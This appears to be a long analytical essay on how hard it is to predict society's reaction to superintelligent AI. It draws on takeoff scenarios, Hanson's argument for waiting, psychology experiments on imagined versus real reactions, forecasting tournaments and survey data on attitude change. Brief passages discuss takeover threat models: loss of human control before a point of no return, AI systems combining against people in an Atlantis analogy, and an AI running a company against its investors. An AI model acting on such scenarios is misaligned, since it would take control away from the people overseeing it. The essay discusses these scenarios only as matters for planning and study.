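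Failures can also cluster in time, because the years just before superintelligence may be the most disruptive, whenever they come. Suppose a prediction's premises have a 2% chance of failing in an ordinary year and a 15% chance in each of the last three years before arrival. If arrival is three years away, the probability that the premises still hold when it comes is 0.61. If it is 24 years away, they must also hold through 21 ordinary years, and the probability falls to 0.40. Under these assumptions, an early arrival leaves less time for slow social change but doesn't reduce the change that AI itself causes. People who expect superintelligence in 2027 therefore can't safely assume that the society that meets it will be like the society of 2026, even though hardly any voters will have died and few officials will have left.

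### Fast and slow takeoff

The length of takeoff is a separate question from its date. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at that rate the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

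The year-and-a-half version includes an American presidential election, unlike the one-year version. Candidates would have to say what they thought about AI that was already automating research, and voters could replace the government during the takeoff. In the one-year version, the officials already in office would have to handle everything with the laws and staff they had. Predicting their reaction would be much like making an ordinary political forecast about known people, although they would face something no government has faced before.

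A takeoff that lasted a decade or more would give society time to change and learn before superintelligence arrived. Courts would hear cases about AI accidents, insurers would price them, and children would grow up using systems better than their teachers at most subjects. These changes would make today's predictions less accurate, but forecasters would also see how people respond to AI and could improve their predictions over time. In a fast takeoff, they would get little of that evidence, so today's forecast may be nearly as good as any they make later.

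A fast takeoff could also come late. If AI progress stalled for twenty years and then leapt ahead, superintelligence would arrive in a society with different leaders and values from today's but almost no experience with human-level AI. That combination may make this the hardest case to predict.

The speed of takeoff also affects whose reactions we need to predict. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik asks whether a few developers or society as a whole will mainly control the outcome. If a single project gets far ahead within months, a few dozen executives, engineers and security officials may determine most of what happens, and public opinion will matter only to the extent that it influences them. If progress spreads gradually through many firms and countries, then voters, courts and regulators will have much more influence. A small group can be easier to study than a whole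 public, but its actions are more likely to depend on the quirks of one or two people.

In 2014, Tomasik predicted that early work on AI would be less valuable than it seemed, partly because "society will pick up the slack" once the topic became prominent. In February 2015, after Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all spoken about the danger, he added that the publicity had come far sooner than he had imagined. He was right that attention would grow, but he thought it would take longer. Schubert's sleepwalk bias would lead us to expect this kind of error, although publicity is far short of an adequate response.

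Even in a slow takeoff, people could lose control before superintelligence appears. Zvi distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. If the point of no return comes before superintelligence, only reactions before that point could make a difference. Society would then have even less time to change, and predictions about what governments do afterwards would be of little practical interest.

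### Hanson's case for waiting

If people today can't foresee the society that will face superintelligence, perhaps they should leave the problem to that society. Robin Hanson defended this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019). He argued that people will know more about AI later, including how it works and how the economy uses it, and will have more to spend because resources saved now can grow. For most problems, he thought it made sense to wait until they appear in some substantial form.

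Hanson argues that a research field is worth building only when the time it takes to build is roughly the time left before anyone needs it. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. It would have been absurd for them to found a field on any of these, because they had no idea what a nuclear weapon was, and the states that would one day own such weapons didn't exist.

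He restated the case in 2022 in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on Overcoming Bias. He argues that if a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. People have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and money invested today will pay for more analysis once that detail is available. Larger failures, such as an AI that runs a company and ignores its investors, seem to him much like the coups and mutinies that governments and owners already know how to guard against.

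Hanson allows an exception for sudden arrival. If a single system might appear without warning and at once become too powerful to influence, people can act only beforehand, and since they don't know when it will appear, they have to start immediately. If superintelligence is on average two centuries away but equally likely to arrive in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year, which he thinks is high enough to justify doing something. But he considers sudden arrival unlikely because innovation consists mostly of small improvements. His example is the speed of the best locomotives, which has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. If progress is steady and we are only halfway to superintelligence, the chance of its arrival in the next few years is much lower than 0.5% a year.

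In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He dismissed researchers' usual estimate of 40 or 50 years because they gave much longer times when asked when most people would lose their jobs. The recent survey still shows that inconsistency, in the gap between 2042 and 2098. Other parts of his case are weaker now because much of the evidence he relied on has changed. He said that experienced AI researchers were pretty uniformly telling people "We're not close". In the survey, researchers' main estimate fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024, and METR has since found AI speeding up the work of a leading laboratory. Hanson could still be right about the century, since human-level AI hasn't arrived.

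Those changes matter to his argument even if he is right that progress comes in small steps. He makes an exception for sudden arrival, but gradual progress also defeats the case for waiting if superintelligence is close. By his own test, if a field takes ten years to build, work on it should already have started for an arrival in 2030 and should start about now for one in 2042. The financial argument for waiting also weakens if arrival is close. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows more than threefold by 2050 but by only 16% in three years, which does little to make up for three years of lost work.

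Hanson's case for waiting also depends on predicting how people will react. He expects them to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, but the signs will help only if people act on them. He argues for waiting because we know too little about the later society to plan on its behalf, but then we also know too little to be sure that it will respond in time. He does worry that years of public alarm about AI before there is an acute problem could teach people to treat such warnings as fear-mongering and ignore them when the danger is real.

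### What can't wait

Ord grants that nearsightedness favours later work, but he also points out in his 2014 essay that some work has to be done in stages, each building on the last, and extra money at the end can't speed it up. For example, a government that doubles its budget in 2030 can't hire inspectors with ten years' experience if nobody started training them in 2020. Ord concludes that early effort should go mostly into choosing a direction, improving skills and enlarging the group of people who can help, since all of these help whatever form the threat takes.

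A newer reason to wait is that AI may soon plan better than we can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) accepts that people can leave some problems to later AI help, but argues that other problems will arrive before that help does, and that some chances to act will have passed by then. The rules for who may command the first very capable systems are plausibly one such problem, because people would have to decide whom superintelligent advisers answer to before asking them to write those rules.

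The clearest reason to act early is that some choices can't be undone. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a laboratory trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and may also be able to steal the model's weights. Tightening security a year later would not undo the theft. By contrast, a better-informed legislature can later correct a mistaken rule about reporting accidents.

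Gradual change can close off choices too. In *Linkpost*, a 2022 online discussion of Hanson's essay, a critic who appears to be Kokotajlo imagines that European explorers reach an island called Atlantis in 1500. Cliffs protect it from invasion, and its laws forbid islanders to learn European languages or to understand European technology, though they may use it. The Atlanteans bring in Europeans as slaves, servants and craftsmen. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Each step was slow and the Atlanteans chose it, but the critic thinks that long before 1800 they should have feared losing their rights or their lives.

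The two men disagree mostly about whether AI systems would combine against people. Hanson doubts they would, since humans will build the systems and each will start out serving a particular owner. The story can't settle this because one of its premises is that the Europeans would act together. It does show why waiting can be unsafe even when change is gradual. In 1500 the Atlanteans could easily have limited the number of newcomers, but by 1800 they would have needed the newcomers' consent.

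Hanson also replied in the same discussion that even if AI might come within a few decades, we should act now only if we can do something useful about it that beats investing the money. This is a fair demand, and it rules out much detailed planning. A plan that works only if voters in 2045 panic after an accident, or only if they stay calm, isn't worth much today. The regulatory capacity that Winter and Bullock recommend, such as an agency with trained staff and the power to investigate, is useful in either case.

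As the Lucas critique implies, creating such an agency would also change how society later reacts. People in 2026 can't foresee most of what will happen before 2050, but they know somewhat more about the institutions they set up themselves, and some of those last. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration, which still decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, traces its powers to a 1906 law.

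## Experiments on predicting people and societies

Planners usually predict how people would react to an AI accident by imagining the accident or asking others to imagine it. Psychologists have compared such imagined reactions with what people do when an event actually happens. The two can differ greatly even within the same society and the same few minutes, before anything has had time to change.

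### Imagined and actual reactions

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine a job interview in which the interviewer, a 32-year-old man, asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether they think it is important for women to wear bras to work. The researchers told the women to write how they thought they would react, not how they thought they should.

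The researchers then staged the interview with fifty women who had answered advertisements for a research assistant's job and believed the interview was real. A hidden camera filmed them. Half, chosen at random, got the three harassing questions. The other half got questions, such as whether people found them morbid, that an earlier group of women had rated as equally surprising but not harassing.

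| Reaction to the harassing questions | Imagined (197 women) | Actual (25 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
| Politely asks why or objects | 62% | 40% |
| Leaves the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Reports the interviewer | 6% | 0% |
| Feels angry | 27% | 16% |
| Feels afraid | 2% | 40% |

Few of the women who imagined the interview thought they would be afraid, but fear mattered most in the real interviews. The more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to confront the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40), while her anger made almost no difference. Nerves about the job don't explain their fear, because women who were asked questions that were only odd were significantly less afraid.

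The researchers recruited the two groups differently, which weakens the comparison because the women may have differed in more than whether the event was real. The group of 25 is also small. If 11% of such women would refuse to answer, a group that size would still contain no refusals about one time in twenty, though 11% is far below 68%.

*People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes a similar experiment that the psychologist Kerry Kawakami and her colleagues ran in 2009 on people who witness racism. Some of the 120 volunteers, none of whom were black, each sat in a room with a white actor and a black actor who were posing as fellow participants. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on his way out. The white actor then said nothing, said that he hated it when black people did that, or, far worse, used a racial slur. When the black actor came back, the volunteer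 rated their mood and chose one of the two as a partner for a word task. Other volunteers only read about this or watched it on video, and predicted what they would feel and do.

Press accounts give slightly different figures. Yong reports that 10–20% of those who read about the events said they would choose the white partner. York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think* reports that 63% of those in the room chose him after hearing him make a racist comment. Subrahmanyan, a Yale student journalist who spoke to members of the team, gives 25% for readers, 17% for viewers of the video and 71% for those in the room. Whichever figures are right, the gap between readers and those in the room is at least 38 percentage points. The people who heard a racist remark were also no more upset than those who heard nothing.

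Watching the video didn't improve people's predictions, so a more vivid description of an AI accident may not make a survey about it much more accurate. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green has tested role-play as a way to predict decisions. Role-play at least makes people act against opponents instead of just watching.

Researchers have offered several explanations for why the volunteers predicted their own reactions so badly. Elizabeth Dunn, one of Kawakami's co-authors, thinks that people who hear a slur may tell themselves it was a joke. Another co-author, John Dovidio, points to unconscious bias and surprise. In a commentary that Subrahmanyan summarises, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie suggested that people who read about the incident thought of themselves as egalitarians, while people in the room thought of themselves as cooperative research participants with a task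 to do.

Smith and Mackie's explanation matters for predicting reactions to AI. A civil servant who is asked at home to imagine an AI accident may answer as a worried parent. When an accident happens, she will have a job description, a manager and a list of people she must consult before speaking publicly. A forecast based on her answer could be badly wrong even if she answered honestly and neither she nor her country had changed.

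*Confronting intergroup bias* (Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino, 2019) reviewed the research on racism and sexism and found that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them. But people sometimes underestimate their reactions too, so it would be a mistake to scale down every prediction of outrage. The women in the interview study, for example, underestimated their fear. In *The Zoom solution*, a study of online conversations between people who disagreed, participants spent less time in conflict than they had forecast and liked their partners about one and a half standard deviations more.

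These experiments add a term to the formula for a forecaster's error. The formula assumed that a forecaster who holds society fixed at least knows how people would react today, which is $P(R \mid s_0)$. If she relies on imagined reactions, she has only an estimate of it. Call her forecast $F$. Then

$$F - P(R) = \big[F - P(R \mid s_0)\big] + \big[P(R \mid s_0) - P(R)\big]$$

The left-hand bracket is the error about people today, and the right-hand one is the error from ignoring social change. For refusing to answer a question in the interview, the left-hand bracket alone is about 0.68. The two errors may add up or cancel. If a poll today overstates the share of people who would give up a chatbot after it caused a disaster by 30 points, and the true share rises by 30 points by 2045, the poll will be right about 2045 by luck.

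Schubert thinks forecasters underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster, whereas these volunteers expected to do more than they did. Both can be true because Schubert is concerned with what societies do over years, and the experiments lasted minutes. Most of the women who asked the interviewer why he had asked his questions waited until he invited questions at the end. Similarly, people might say nothing at work about a frightening AI product but complain once somebody gives them a safe way to do it.

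### Whether people expect to change

People may also predict the future badly because they don't expect to change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, tested this on more than 19,000 people. In the largest of their six studies, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality questionnaire as they were then, and again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later.

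The researchers compared how much people of one age expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. For instance, they compared how much 18-year-olds expected to change by 28 with how much 28-year-olds remembered changing since 18. At every age they could test, people expected less change than the older group remembered. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked 2,717 people about values such as security and success, and 7,130 people about preferences such as their favourite food and their best friend. In both cases the gap narrowed with age, but people over 50 still showed it.

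In a smaller study of 170 people, some said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band play in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see the band they had liked best ten years ago play next week.

Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the studies had no data on how much people had actually changed, only on what they remembered. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this with a national American survey that gave 3,808 adults a personality test twice, about nine years apart. The agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.52, where higher numbers mean less change. In their own study, the agreement was 0.51 between current and remembered personality and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change and to predict too little. However, the survey used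 a different personality test and different people, so the match between 0.52 and 0.51 may be partly a coincidence.

A statistical objection goes deeper. Suppose a person's score for some trait is 5 today and is equally likely to be 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, so she predicts no change, but she is certain to change by 2 points. In general, if $c$ is her current score and $X$ her future one,

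$$\big|c - E[X]\big| \le E\big|c - X\big|$$

The left side is the change implied by her average expectation, and the right side is the average amount she will change. The left side can never be larger. The same thing happens with preferences. If each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, the best guess for each is that it will stay the same, yet on average two will change. A group of perfect forecasters could therefore appear to have the illusion.

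One follow-up study largely avoids this problem. In it, 1,163 people reported how much they had changed overall in the past ten years and how much they expected to change in the next ten, so they could answer "a lot" without knowing how they would change. They still expected less change than older people remembered. This result also depends on memory, but it is hard to explain by the statistics alone.

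A similar distinction applies to forecasts about society. If public support for banning some kind of AI is equally likely to rise or fall by 20 points before 2045, today's level is the best single guess, even though it is certain to be wrong by 20 points. A forecaster who gives today's level may still expect it to change. The mistake would be for her or her readers to plan as though the figure were reliable.

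In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) dealt with the problem of memory by following 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, the students changed 0.72 standard deviations more than they had predicted and 0.51 more than they later remembered. This casts some doubt on using memories as a standard, although here they would have made the illusion look smaller than it was.

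Part of this apparent change may be noise. Someone who answers the same questionnaire twice will give slightly different answers even if her character hasn't changed, and the difference counts as change. Scores taken two weeks apart correlated at 0.80 on the researchers' five-item personality measure and at 0.92 on their ten-item measure. The ten-item measure, which has less noise, was the only one of the six measures that didn't fit the general pattern.

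Students in the year-long study also made larger errors when their personality scores fell than when they rose. Those whose scores fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but dropped by about 12 on average. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of about 8 points and gained about 13. Most of the underestimate therefore came from people who didn't foresee getting worse. Anyone who argues that later societies will handle AI better than ours should check for the same bias. But the students were predicting their own characters, and people can be optimistic about themselves while being pessimistic about their country.

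### From individuals to groups

A dispute about life satisfaction shows why findings about individuals may not carry over to societies. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three rounds of a national survey, with 2,390 people over about 18 years. Average satisfaction hardly changed between rounds. Younger people overestimated how satisfied they would become, and older people underestimated it. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change.

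*Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) analysed the same survey and came to the opposite conclusion. It compared the steady average to the average height of a skyscraper's lifts, which stays much the same although every lift is moving. When it measured each person's change separately, people's life satisfaction had changed more than they expected. Harris and Busseri's figures are consistent with both conclusions. Of their participants, 36% expected too little change, 26% expected too much and 38% were accurate.

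The average often matters more than individuals for predicting a society. An election depends on how many people vote each way, so if a million voters turn against AI while another million come round to it, the result is the same. The end-of-history illusion therefore gives only weak support to the claim that societies will change more than we expect. The illusion matters more if a few people make the decisions, as they might in a fast takeoff. If a forecaster wrongly assumes that a particular president or chief executive will hold the same views in ten years, other people's changes of mind may not cancel out the error.

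People may also be better at seeing that others will change. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven, cited by SciTechDaily, says that people hold this belief only about themselves. If so, a forecaster who thinks about strangers may avoid the illusion. However, people often use themselves as a guide to strangers. In 1991 the law professor Anita Hill testified that Clarence Thomas, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court, had sexually harassed her, and most respondents in numerous polls didn't believe her. *Double victimization*, a paper on how observers judge people who put up with harassment, suggests that many of them found her silence suspicious because they predicted that they would have spoken out in her place.

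People can also misjudge someone's feelings because they know which group that person belongs to. *Stereotypes Skew Our Predictions of Others' Pains and Pleasures*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments on this by Mina Cikara and her collaborators. Students at the annual Harvard-Yale football game overestimated how unhappy a "Yale" fan would be after a defeat, but were more accurate about a fan whose university they weren't told. People made the same mistake when they knew a person's political party. Time pressure made such forecasts less extreme, perhaps because people first consider how anyone would feel and only then adjust for the person's group.

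Many predictions about AI use group labels like these, such as how Republicans would respond to mass unemployment or how the Chinese public would respond to an American breakthrough. A forecaster could first ask how people in general would respond, and give the label much weight only if some evidence supports it. But the experiments measured feelings about political and sporting wins and losses, and governments differ in ways that football fans don't. For example, the Chinese state can censor news of an accident, and leaving that out for fear of stereotyping would be a mistake.

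### Forecasting tournaments

A direct way to test predictions about society is to have people forecast published statistics and wait for the results. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, did this with social scientists in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). The participants forecast trends that social scientists commonly study, including life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, political polarisation, ideological preferences, and bias about race and women's careers.

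Each team received past data for its chosen subject and forecast its monthly figures for the coming year. The first round, in 2020, drew 86 teams and 359 forecasts. Six months later the organisers supplied newer data, let existing teams revise their forecasts and allowed new teams to join. In this second round, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts.

Grossmann and his colleagues compared these forecasts with three simple statistical methods. One predicts that a figure will return to its historical average, another (a random walk) predicts that it will stay near its latest value, and the third extends a straight line through the past data. They also asked 802 members of the public for forecasts. On average, the social scientists did no better than the simple methods or the public's combined forecast.

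The more accurate teams tended to have expertise in the particular subject and members from several disciplines, use simple models, and base their forecasts on past data instead of theory or intuition alone. Nobody assigned these traits to teams at random, so perhaps careful people tend to choose simple models and would also have done well with complicated ones.

This result counts against expert forecasts but gives some support to projecting present attitudes a short way ahead. Even though the forecast year included a pandemic and a bitterly fought presidential election, forecasters struggled to improve on methods that assume little will change or that old trends will continue. If superintelligent AI arrives within a year or so, today's averages may be a decent guide to what the public will then think about familiar subjects.

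However, a year is too short to tell us much about 2050, because a slow drift matters more over longer periods. Suppose support for a policy moves up or down at random by about half a percentage point each month, and also drifts upwards by a tenth of a point each month. After a year, the drift adds up to 1.2 points and the random movements typically to about 1.7, so a forecast of no change looks good and few people would notice the drift. After 24 years, the drift adds up to nearly 29 points and the random movements typically to about 8.5, so a forecast of no change would be far off even though the process is the same.

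The tournament also tested forecasts of averages, not decisions. Average attitudes to AI could stay the same while a court, a minister or a war leads a government to switch from encouraging AI companies to seizing their computers. The forecasters had past data on every subject, but no monthly figures exist for how people feel about a superintelligence, so neither the social scientists nor a straight-line extrapolation would have anything to start from.

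### Forecasts over 25 years

Hardly anyone has scored political forecasts made decades ahead, the kind that matter if superintelligent AI arrives late. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, and several colleagues did so in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). They used forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which experts estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, all of these periods had ended, so the forecasts could be compared with what happened.

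Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it better than experts on other subjects, but specialists had no such advantage on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where expertise had made no difference to the shorter forecasts. A five-year record may therefore indicate which 25-year forecasts deserve some trust.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a bomb takes years to build and needs reactors or enrichment plants, a large budget and a government that wants it. Experts can watch for these things and rule out most countries. But borders can change within months after a regime falls, as they did when the Soviet Union broke up. If so, experts might predict fairly well which states will be able to run a large AI project in 2045, since that needs power stations, chips and engineers. They would find it much harder to predict whether the public in one of those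 states will turn against the project after an accident.

Tetlock and his colleagues chose questions that the experts had a good chance of answering correctly. The things they asked about change slowly, and in most countries they don't change at all. If two countries out of a hundred acquire nuclear weapons, someone who predicts that none will is right about 98 of them without knowing anything. Comparing specialists with other experts helps with this problem, since everyone could make the same easy guess. But the specialists' lead also depended partly on which rare events happened. It would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war before then would have eliminated it. One rare event could therefore have reversed the conclusion about their skill, and superintelligent AI would be at least as unusual an event.

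### Scored forecasts about AI

Most scored forecasts about AI concern what it can do, not how people will respond to it. They are still relevant because predictions of people's reactions often depend on predictions of AI's capabilities, and because they show how misleading a single accurate prediction can be. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) revisits a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Their date for writing a high school history essay, 2023, was exactly right, but by Alexander's count they were too early on six other milestones and too late on six.

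The same survey in 2022 was much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers' middle estimate and none came later. The researchers had given eight of these nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They also gave future dates for things that AI had already done. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

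Alexander thinks many respondents don't work out a date. They give the number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, and they give about the same number whenever someone asks. This habit happened to produce good answers in 2016. A date based on firm reasoning would have changed only if there was news, but the typical predicted date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys.

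People who predict reactions may have the same habit. If someone always says that serious regulation is five years away, the forecast she makes five years before a law passes will seem right, and her others will seem wrong. To tell whether she can predict regulation, we would need her answers to the same question over many years, and few people who write about AI and society have left such a record. The questions would also have to be precise enough to score. Barnett's forecast that the United States will adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in AI models could be hard to score because people may disagree about which requirements are "sensible".

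Metaculus, a website where people forecast thousands of events and receive points for accuracy, offers more relevant evidence. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Some of the AI questions are about what people would do, such as whether Google would release an interface to one of its language models by a certain date. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule for turning past frequencies into probabilities by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. So forecasters knew something about AI, though either they knew less about it than about other topics or the AI questions happened to be harder.

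The simple rule is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened $s$ times in $n$ chances, the rule puts the probability that it will happen next time at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If ten AI accidents have led to no new law, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1 in 12, or about 8%, that the next one will. For the first accident involving a superintelligence, a strict forecaster would count no earlier cases, and the rule would give 50%. A forecaster who counts the ten earlier accidents as the same kind of event would get 8%. Nearly all the difference comes from deciding which past accidents to count.

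## Surveys of how attitudes to technology change

Few real attitudes move as fast as support for the imaginary policy in the tournament example, which gained 1.2 points a year through drift alone. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) measured how fast 483 attitudes changed in the General Social Survey (GSS), which has questioned samples of American adults since 1972. The median attitude moved by 0.24 percentage points a year, and only about one in twenty moved by 0.97 or more. Support for same-sex marriage, the paper's subject, grew by 1.76 points a year.

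A forecaster in 2026 who carried each of these rates forward in a straight line would expect the following changes, in percentage points:

| Rate of change | By 2029 | By 2042 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median attitude (0.24 a year) | 0.7 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Faster than 95% of attitudes (0.97 a year) | 2.9 | 15.5 | 23.3 |
| Same-sex marriage (1.76 a year) | 5.3 | 28.2 | 42.2 |

At the median rate of change, a poll from 2026 would be off by only about six points in 2050, too little to reverse any but a narrow majority. But Rosenfeld tried to exclude questions whose subject itself kept changing, as AI does. He gives the Vietnam War as an example. Between 1964 and 1972, as the war went badly, the share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out rose from 22.5% to 56.9%, or 4.3 points a year. Opinions about AI may change more like opinions about that war than like opinions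 about, say, abortion.

### Who changes when an average moves

An average can move because people change their minds or because different people make up the population. Suppose that each year newcomers replace a share $r$ of adults, that support among the newcomers is $g$ points higher than among the people who die or leave, and that support among everyone else changes by $m$ points. If the population stays the same size, total support changes by

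$$\Delta = r\,g + (1-r)\,m$$

The first term is cohort replacement. If $r$ is 2%, a generous round figure, and the gap is 30 points, cohort replacement adds 0.6 points a year. At that rate it can never add more than 2 points a year, even if every newcomer is in favour and everyone who leaves was against. Cohort replacement alone would need a gap of 88 points to produce the whole rise in support for same-sex marriage, so many Americans must have changed their minds. Rosenfeld found that from 1992 views of gay rights became more favourable in every birth cohort.

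Forecasters can partly predict cohort replacement, because the people who will be 42 in 2050 are 18 now and can already answer surveys. Changes of mind are harder to predict. They are also harder to measure, because a survey that questions new people each time can't show whether anyone's change lasts. Researchers need a panel survey for that, in which they interview the same people more than once.

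Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used GSS panels that interviewed people three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Imagine a woman who opposes some policy in 2008 and supports it in 2010. If she really changed her mind, her 2010 answer is the better guide to what she will tell the interviewer in 2012. If her view is settled and one of the two answers came from a passing mood or a misread question, both are equally good guides. Calling the three answers $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, they fitted

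$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\phi\,y_2 + (1-\phi)\,y_1\big]$$

to 183 questions. Here $\beta$ measures how predictable the third answer is, and $\phi$ is the weight on the more recent of the earlier two. A $\phi$ of 0.5 points to settled views, and a $\phi$ near 1 to changes that last.

For 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%, they found no evidence of lasting change at all. The other 60% had mostly changed very little. On most questions, by their estimate, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change within two years, and on none did more than 5%. One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If all the switches were noise, about half of the switchers, or 129, would give their new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey count the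 extra 18 as lasting changes. (The true number is probably nearer 37, since some of those who really changed would be among the expected 129, but that is still under 2% of the sample.)

Their follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), used a different statistical method and analysed each panel separately, for a total of 536 tests. Settled views fitted the data better in 71% of the tests, lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The results favoured lasting change in every panel for only three questions, all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars.

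The sociologist Lersch, in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), objected that people may change over longer periods than four years. He used panels that ran for up to 36 years and found some lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that the two sides disagree less than this suggests, because the average change in Lersch's data was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They also analysed 609 questions from five countries and found that, on average, change during the panels accounted for less than a tenth of the lasting variation in people's answers.

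Most adults keep most of their views. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, the attitudes that changed most were confidence in the executive branch, confidence in banks, and people's belief that they could find a good job. The panels covered a financial crisis and a change of president, so people were reacting to events. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change. Support for legalising marijuana rose strongly in the same years, but mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones, so similar trends can have different causes.

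The 2020 method would also miss an event that made everybody more afraid of AI by the same amount, because $\alpha$ would absorb the whole shift and $\phi$ would stay at 0.5. The follow-up could allow for such shifts, and a model without them fitted most of its questions well enough. But Vaisey and Kiley think that lasting change, where it occurs, seems to follow major public events. The arrival of superintelligent AI would be such an event, unless its owners kept it secret.

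### Same-sex marriage, abortion and cloning

In 1988, 11.6% of respondents to the US General Social Survey agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry. This rose to 39% by 2008 and 59.2% by 2016. Rosenfeld cites several scholars of the subject who did not expect this change. They thought, some as late as 2013 or 2014, that campaigning for same-sex marriage would backfire because Americans would not accept it soon.

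Past trends would also have misled forecasters. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" had risen since 1973 and stood at 77% in 1991, but fell to 66% by 1993. Rosenfeld attributes the decline partly to Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign, which made him the most powerful ally the gay rights movement had ever had, and partly to the many gay people who came out to friends and relatives in the 1990s. To predict the decline from these causes, a forecaster in 1990 would have needed to foresee both.

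A fast change in attitudes does not have to continue. Fortune (2026) reports that in Gallup's separate series, support for same-sex marriage was 27% in 1996. FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* reports that it peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023 and was 65% in a May 2026 survey of 1,001 adults. Support among Democrats and independents has hardly changed, but only 37% of Republicans are now in favour.

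People have argued at least as much about abortion, with little effect on average opinion. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to get a legal abortion, compared with 43.9% in 2016.

Attitudes to a technology can be just as flat. Since 2001 Gallup has asked Americans almost every year whether cloning humans is morally acceptable. The share who said it was rose from 7% in 2001 to 16% in 2018, then was back to 9% in 2026. This opposition may not be settled, because the public has never seen a healthy cloned child, and the history of in vitro fertilisation suggests that seeing one could change attitudes.

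### What happened with IVF

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Bailey writes in *From yuck to yippee* that the early research horrified the public, but that people quickly came to accept it when it produced a healthy girl. In describing opinion before the birth, he cites a 1969 Harris poll.

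Gallup telephoned 2,684 American adults on 4–7 August 1978, within two weeks of the birth of the first IVF baby. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that about 93% had heard of the baby, 60% supported IVF and 28% opposed it. It also reports that 53% said they would use IVF themselves if they wanted a child and could not have one.

People were more familiar with IVF by then. They also knew it could produce a normal baby, which doctors had previously disagreed about. They could now think about a couple with a daughter, and whether they might want the same, instead of judging a laboratory technique.

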